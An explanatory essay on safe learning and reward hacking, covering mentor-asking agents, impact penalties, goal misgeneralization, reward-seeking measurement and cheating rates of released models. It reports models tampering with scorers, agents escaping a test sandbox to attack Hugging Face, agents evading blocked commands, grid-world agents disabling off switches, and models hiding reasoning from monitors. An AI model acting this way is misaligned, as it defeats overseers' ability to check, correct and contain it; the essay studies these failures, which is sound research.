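An agent alone in an unknown world can't be sure of avoiding permanent mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which by itself without trying one, but it can choose safely if a mentor who knows the answer tells it.

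The example also exposes a weakness in Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee, which compares the agent with the mentor from wherever the agent currently is. Once an agent is in Hell, nothing anyone does makes a difference, so the agent matches the mentor perfectly. Only the theorem about unprecedented events therefore protects against ending up there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the total rewards of an agent and a mentor who start from the same state, so the agent's total falls behind if it ends up somewhere terrible that the mentor would have avoided.

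Their agent asks for help before acting unless the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough situation. They assume that advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks. Under this and some standard assumptions, the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both shrink towards zero. This matters because Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) showed in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an algorithm must in general either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

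The rate of asking can shrink very slowly, however. If a situation takes $n$ numbers to describe, the limit on requests over $T$ steps grows as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

Ignoring constants, this limit allows requests on about 3 percent of the first million steps when $n = 1$, 53 percent when $n = 10$ and 93 percent when $n = 100$. A robot with a camera receives thousands of numbers at a time, so it would need a much more compact description of its surroundings for the limit to be useful.

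Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the pessimistic agent and prove how quickly it catches up with the best of several mentors. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward could be as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose.

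Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.8 if it carries on as before, and a new scheme would yield 1 if it works. If failure meant a reward of 0, the scheme would be worth trying when its chance of failure was below one in five, but if failure means −1,000, that chance has to be below about one in 5,000. The agent maximizes expected reward, as Armstrong recommended, with the designers' worry built into its beliefs. When even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over.

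Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy won't be the first to cause any sufficiently simple event. Mentors also take control at random so that the agent can learn from them, and these periods become rarer but longer. If each step's reward counts 1 percent less than the previous step's, the schedule in their theorem has mentors in control about 70 percent of the time around the millionth step and 26 percent around the billionth. A practical version might need less help, but the theorem alone does not guarantee that the agent will soon work by itself.

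### Keeping other goals within reach

A mentor may be unavailable or too slow, so an agent also needs some way to judge which of its own actions are safe. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the fact that designers usually correct a reward function after seeing the results. The correction comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as breaking expensive factory equipment. Broken equipment hinders many goals, probably including the intended one.

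Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), therefore penalizes actions that change the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies several auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could go on to collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\varnothing$ mean doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

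$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is the designer's reward and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Suppose the agent could achieve 10, 8 and 6 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing, but 10, 2 and 3 after pushing a crate into a corner. The total change is 9 out of 24, so with $\lambda = 0.67$ pushing the crate costs 0.25. Walking around it might change one value by 1, which costs only 0.03.

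The penalty applies to increases in the agent's ability to pursue goals as well as decreases. A penalty on decreases alone would allow the agent to prevent people from switching it off, because doing so makes it more able to pursue almost every goal.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. The agent could see a reward of 1 for completing its task, but not the experimenters' penalty of 2 for a particular side effect. The table shows which versions achieved the best outcome in each world. "From the start" compares the agent's options with those it had in the starting state, and "from never acting" compares them with those it would have had if it had never acted.

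| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | AUP | From the start | From never acting | Decreases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bumping into a person | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Disabling the off switch | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

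The failures show how a badly chosen default can cause harm. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to stop changes that other people want, so it blocks the pallet. Another agent compares the world with what would have happened if it had never acted, in which case the vase would have fallen off a conveyor belt and broken. This agent collects the reward for rescuing the vase, then puts it back on the belt to avoid further penalties. Full AUP avoids both problems because it compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

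Even this comparison can miss a delayed effect. If an agent does nothing now, it can still disable its off switch at the next step, so disabling it immediately seems to change very little. In Turner and colleagues' example, the unscaled penalty is 1 when it should be about 250. A version of AUP that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch for this reason. The successful version simulated several steps of doing nothing after each action.

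The auxiliary rewards were random numbers, so they contained no information about the side effects, yet as few as five were enough in the crate world. This is the strongest evidence for the method, because it suggests that a designer can protect an unknown goal by protecting others chosen almost arbitrarily. But the worlds were tiny. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that AUP requires the agent to work out the best achievable result for each auxiliary goal, and that it offers neither a principled way to choose $\lambda$ nor a guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their method raises $\lambda$ after each observed harm and lowers it after safe actions, so it helps only with harms that people can detect and can tolerate a few times.

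### What caution costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cautious robot avoids an unforeseen pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. It has no evidence about either, so no amount of caution can make it reject the lava and accept the gold. It can tell them apart only with more information, which it could get by asking the designer, for instance.

Too much caution can also stop an agent from doing its job. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing is therefore the full $\lambda$, and the net reward is $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finishes its task. A designer can start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent becomes useful, but in the crate world small values allowed side effects again.

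Cohen and Hutter's agent hands control to its mentor in such cases, so a person has to be available to take over. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback of their pessimistic imitator too. In a comment on michaelcohen's post, Rohin Shah agreed that avoiding drastic actions in new situations might be enough to prevent an existential catastrophe. But he doubted that a method with no knowledge of human values could be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

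Doing nothing may also be harmful. An AUP agent that lets a pallet pass because blocking it would change too much might let a runaway truck pass for the same reason. The penalty measures how much an action changes, and the agent will accept a large change only if the designer's reward gives it a reason to. Any default has to suit the situation, and inaction is the wrong default when a patient needs treatment.

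We can quantify these costs with a medical example from *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026). A designer lets an AI choose which patients to treat but doesn't know whether the AI shares the designer's goal or has the opposite one. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Among patients aged 40 to 75, 70 percent would benefit, so treating everyone is worth an average of 0.4 per patient and treating nobody is worth 0. The safe default for this group is therefore to treat everyone, without using the AI.

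Among patients aged 18 to 39, only 4 in 9 would benefit, and the default is to treat nobody. The designer can fix the share of patients that the AI treats and restrict the information it uses to choose them.

| Policy for patients aged 18 to 39 | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
| AI treats 4 in 9, with unrestricted information | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| AI treats 1 in 6, with restricted information | 0.17 | −0.06 |

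With unrestricted information, every unit of possible gain adds a unit of possible loss. The restricted policy allows three units of possible gain for each unit of possible loss. Under this policy, the AI receives information that can identify patients who will certainly benefit, but none that could identify a group in which fewer than a third would benefit. The restriction also removes more than 60 percent of the best-case gain. The policy is the best choice for a designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8, while a designer who considers only the worst case would not use the AI at all.

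The model fits cautious optimization only partly, because its AI is either fully aligned with the designer or fully opposed, whereas a proxy reward usually matches the intended goal in most respects. The model's worst case is therefore more hostile than a typical flawed objective. But the model shows that designers have better options than raising or lowering caution, if they can control what the AI is able to exploit.

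It also suggests why companies may prefer less cautious systems. Suppose a company receives all the benefits in the example but bears only half of the worst-case loss, with the weights otherwise unchanged. By Fudenberg and Liang's formulas, the company should let the AI treat 29 percent of the younger patients instead of 17 percent, and give it more information. The best case rises from 0.17 to 0.29, but the full worst-case loss almost triples, from 0.06 to 0.16. Competition could strengthen this incentive, since customers notice when a cautious system turns down a task but rarely learn of an accident it prevented.

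## Whether a cautious reward produces a cautious system

Even a company that accepts the drawbacks of caution may not get a cautious system. The robot in inverse reward design plans from a list of candidate goals, but a trained neural network doesn't. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well in the situations that came up, and several different aims can produce that same behaviour. In *goal misgeneralization*, the network learns a wrong aim and pursues it competently in new situations.

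*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. The designer rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese, but during training the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. A mouse that has learned this skilfully navigates to the empty corner when the cheese is somewhere else. The reward was correct throughout, so a more pessimistic one would not have helped.

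A system trained on a cautious reward could learn the wrong kind of caution. Suppose the reward penalizes a robot for crossing unfamiliar ground, and all the unfamiliar ground in training happens to be dark. The robot might learn to avoid dark ground instead, and later drive onto thin ice because it is pale.

### Choosing training levels by regret

Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of training mazes. One agent always goes to the corner. Another heads for the cheese wherever it is, but gets lost 2 percent of the time.

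| | Goes to the corner | Goes to the cheese, sometimes gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Score when the cheese is in the corner | 1 | 0.98 |
| Score when the cheese is elsewhere | 0 | 0.98 |
| Average score in training | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Largest regret in any maze | 1 | 0.02 |

Ordinary training maximizes the average score, so it favours the agent with the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this for scores between 0 and 1. If training stops once the average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and the two goals conflict in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training levels, the result can be a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal.

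They propose minimax regret instead, but apply it to training levels rather than to candidate goals. An adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, is largest, and the agent trains on those. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise the mouse's regret by choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner. In their model the agent sees the whole level, so an ideal policy has zero regret on every level. A policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal policy's therefore falls short of the best possible score by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, whatever mix of levels it meets later.

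The adversary needs to select mazes for high regret rather than low scores. In a maze where walls cut off the cheese, every agent scores 0, so training there would teach the mouse nothing. The mouse's regret there is also 0, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by picking that maze.

The experiments compared this approach with training on randomly drawn levels. One adversary keeps a collection of levels, adds new random ones when the agent's estimated regret on them is high, and trains the agent on the collection. A more flexible adversary, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to these levels and keeps the edited versions that produce high regret. Both need an estimate of the best possible score to calculate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried both the agent's highest score so far on the level and the true maximum, calculated with an algorithm that solves the maze.

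With random levels, the cheese had to be away from the corner in about 10 percent of training mazes for the mouse to learn to seek it. Below that, the mouse still did well in ordinary mazes but went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. With either adversary, 1 percent was enough. ACCEL with the true maximum did best, largely preventing misgeneralization in all three types of environment even when the two goals required different behavior in only one training level in 100,000.

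The weaker versions failed when such levels were very rare, because an adversary can't repeat a level it has never found. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits also never turned an ordinary level into one where the goals required different behavior. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even if no original training level was of this kind.

A different failure occurred in a game where the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time collecting keys it didn't need. ACCEL did worse than random training here when it used the agent's highest past score on a level to estimate how much better the agent could have done. The agent rarely did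 well by chance in levels with few chests, so its highest score there was low and the adversary's estimate was too small.

The method also assumes that the reward is right in the rare levels, where designers are likely to have made mistakes. If the reward in some strange level is far too high for the wrong behaviour, an agent that behaves well there has high regret under that reward. The adversary would then select that level, and training would remove the good behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases and suggest that future work treat the goal as uncertain there, which would combine their method with something like inverse reward design.

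### Learning to satisfy the grader

A language model may instead learn to aim for the reward itself. During training, what the *grader* rewards usually coincides with what the designer wants, as the corner and the cheese did. The grader may be a reward model, a test program or a monitor. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses the term *reward-seeking* for behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt reveals that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

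Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering who scores its work, and a reward-seeker may behave well if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, measure the tendency by changing what a model believes. They write artificial news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and train two copies of the model on them. For one copy, the documents imply that graders reward a certain way of writing loops in the programming language Python, called list comprehensions, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The *grader gap* is

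$$\text{rate of comprehensions, copy 1} - \text{rate of comprehensions, copy 2}.$$

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows the leadership has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0. A single copy would be harder to interpret because, if it started writing comprehensions, it might have inferred that users want them too, or the mention of comprehensions in the documents might have made it more likely to write them.

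They checked the measure on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack. The grader gap was 86 points for a model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. A second model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which was consistent with Redwood's view that it had learned reward hacking less deeply.

They then applied the measure to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while preferences between the other authorities, such as users and developers, changed less and stayed near zero. So the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's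 on what the model believed graders reward. The result was similar in a test that put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, because it compares versions of one model. But the run focused on capabilities and the versions had received no safety training, so we can't infer how strongly the released o3 seeks reward, let alone how strongly a late-2026 model does.

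A reward-seeking model trained on a pessimistic reward may learn that its grader currently rewards caution. It could then act cautiously in training and stop when it believes that nobody is grading it, or that a different grader is. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about a perfect grader, which would still have no influence when the model thinks it isn't being graded. Choosing levels by regret would not reliably detect this either, because a model that does exactly what the grader rewards has no regret by the grader's scores, whatever level the adversary picks.

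### How often finished models cheat

Tests of released models can at least measure how often they exploit flawed objectives. Gray Swan measured cheating rates for 20 models. Faisal reports that the tests used 25 scenarios across 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

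| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Reward hacking therefore persists, but its rate varies widely between models. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences in the ranking mean little, but chance can't explain the difference between 4 and 50 percent. An average rate of 4 percent could mean that a model cheats occasionally in all 25 scenarios, or that it cheats every time in one and never in the rest.

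The rates do not measure how serious a cheat is, and an attack on an outside company matters more than many skipped unit tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

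How often a model cheats also depends on its circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. Among those who saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. On a later problem with no record of teammates' work, the cheating rate was 70 percent among agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent among those who had seen an empty record. An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may therefore cheat more often in a team.

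Task difficulty also affects how often models cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. The paper suggests that post-training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution remains within the model's reach. Simple changes that made the environments harder to exploit lowered the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7 percent, without reducing task success.

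Testers also miss some cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, uses a language model to search for it and treats the results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures reflect what its review tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants known loopholes in tasks so that software can reliably detect when a model uses one. This makes the count more accurate for the planted loopholes, but a model may still find others.

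### What laboratories have disclosed about training

These rates can't show which training method made the difference. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, but two releases can differ in their data, size, training tasks and safety training as well as their rewards. Greater ability doesn't explain the pattern either. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, found conflicting evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. In two of the studies it covers, more capable models generally cheated more, with exceptions for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. In a third, more capable models cheated less.

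To learn whether cautious rewards reduce cheating, a laboratory would have to train two copies of a model identically except for the reward, then test both in unfamiliar situations. The review does not mention ensembles, pessimistic rewards or KL penalties, so readers can't tell from it whether the developers of the models in the table used them.

In April 2026, OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins unusually often. A reward model it had built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used some of these answers to train later models, which made the pattern stronger. The developers of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, reported that agents were cheating by looking up solutions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They blocked certain commands that the agents could use to do this, but the agents tried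 other commands instead.

Laboratories can also monitor the notes that models write while reasoning. Rogero warns that if developers build such a monitor into the reward, a model may learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating.

Anthropic found that models that learned to reward-hack also became much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A method called *inoculation prompting* worked better. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so a model that cheats is still following instructions. Researchers don't fully understand why this helps and have found gaps in the protection. Anthropic recommends using the method alongside other safeguards.
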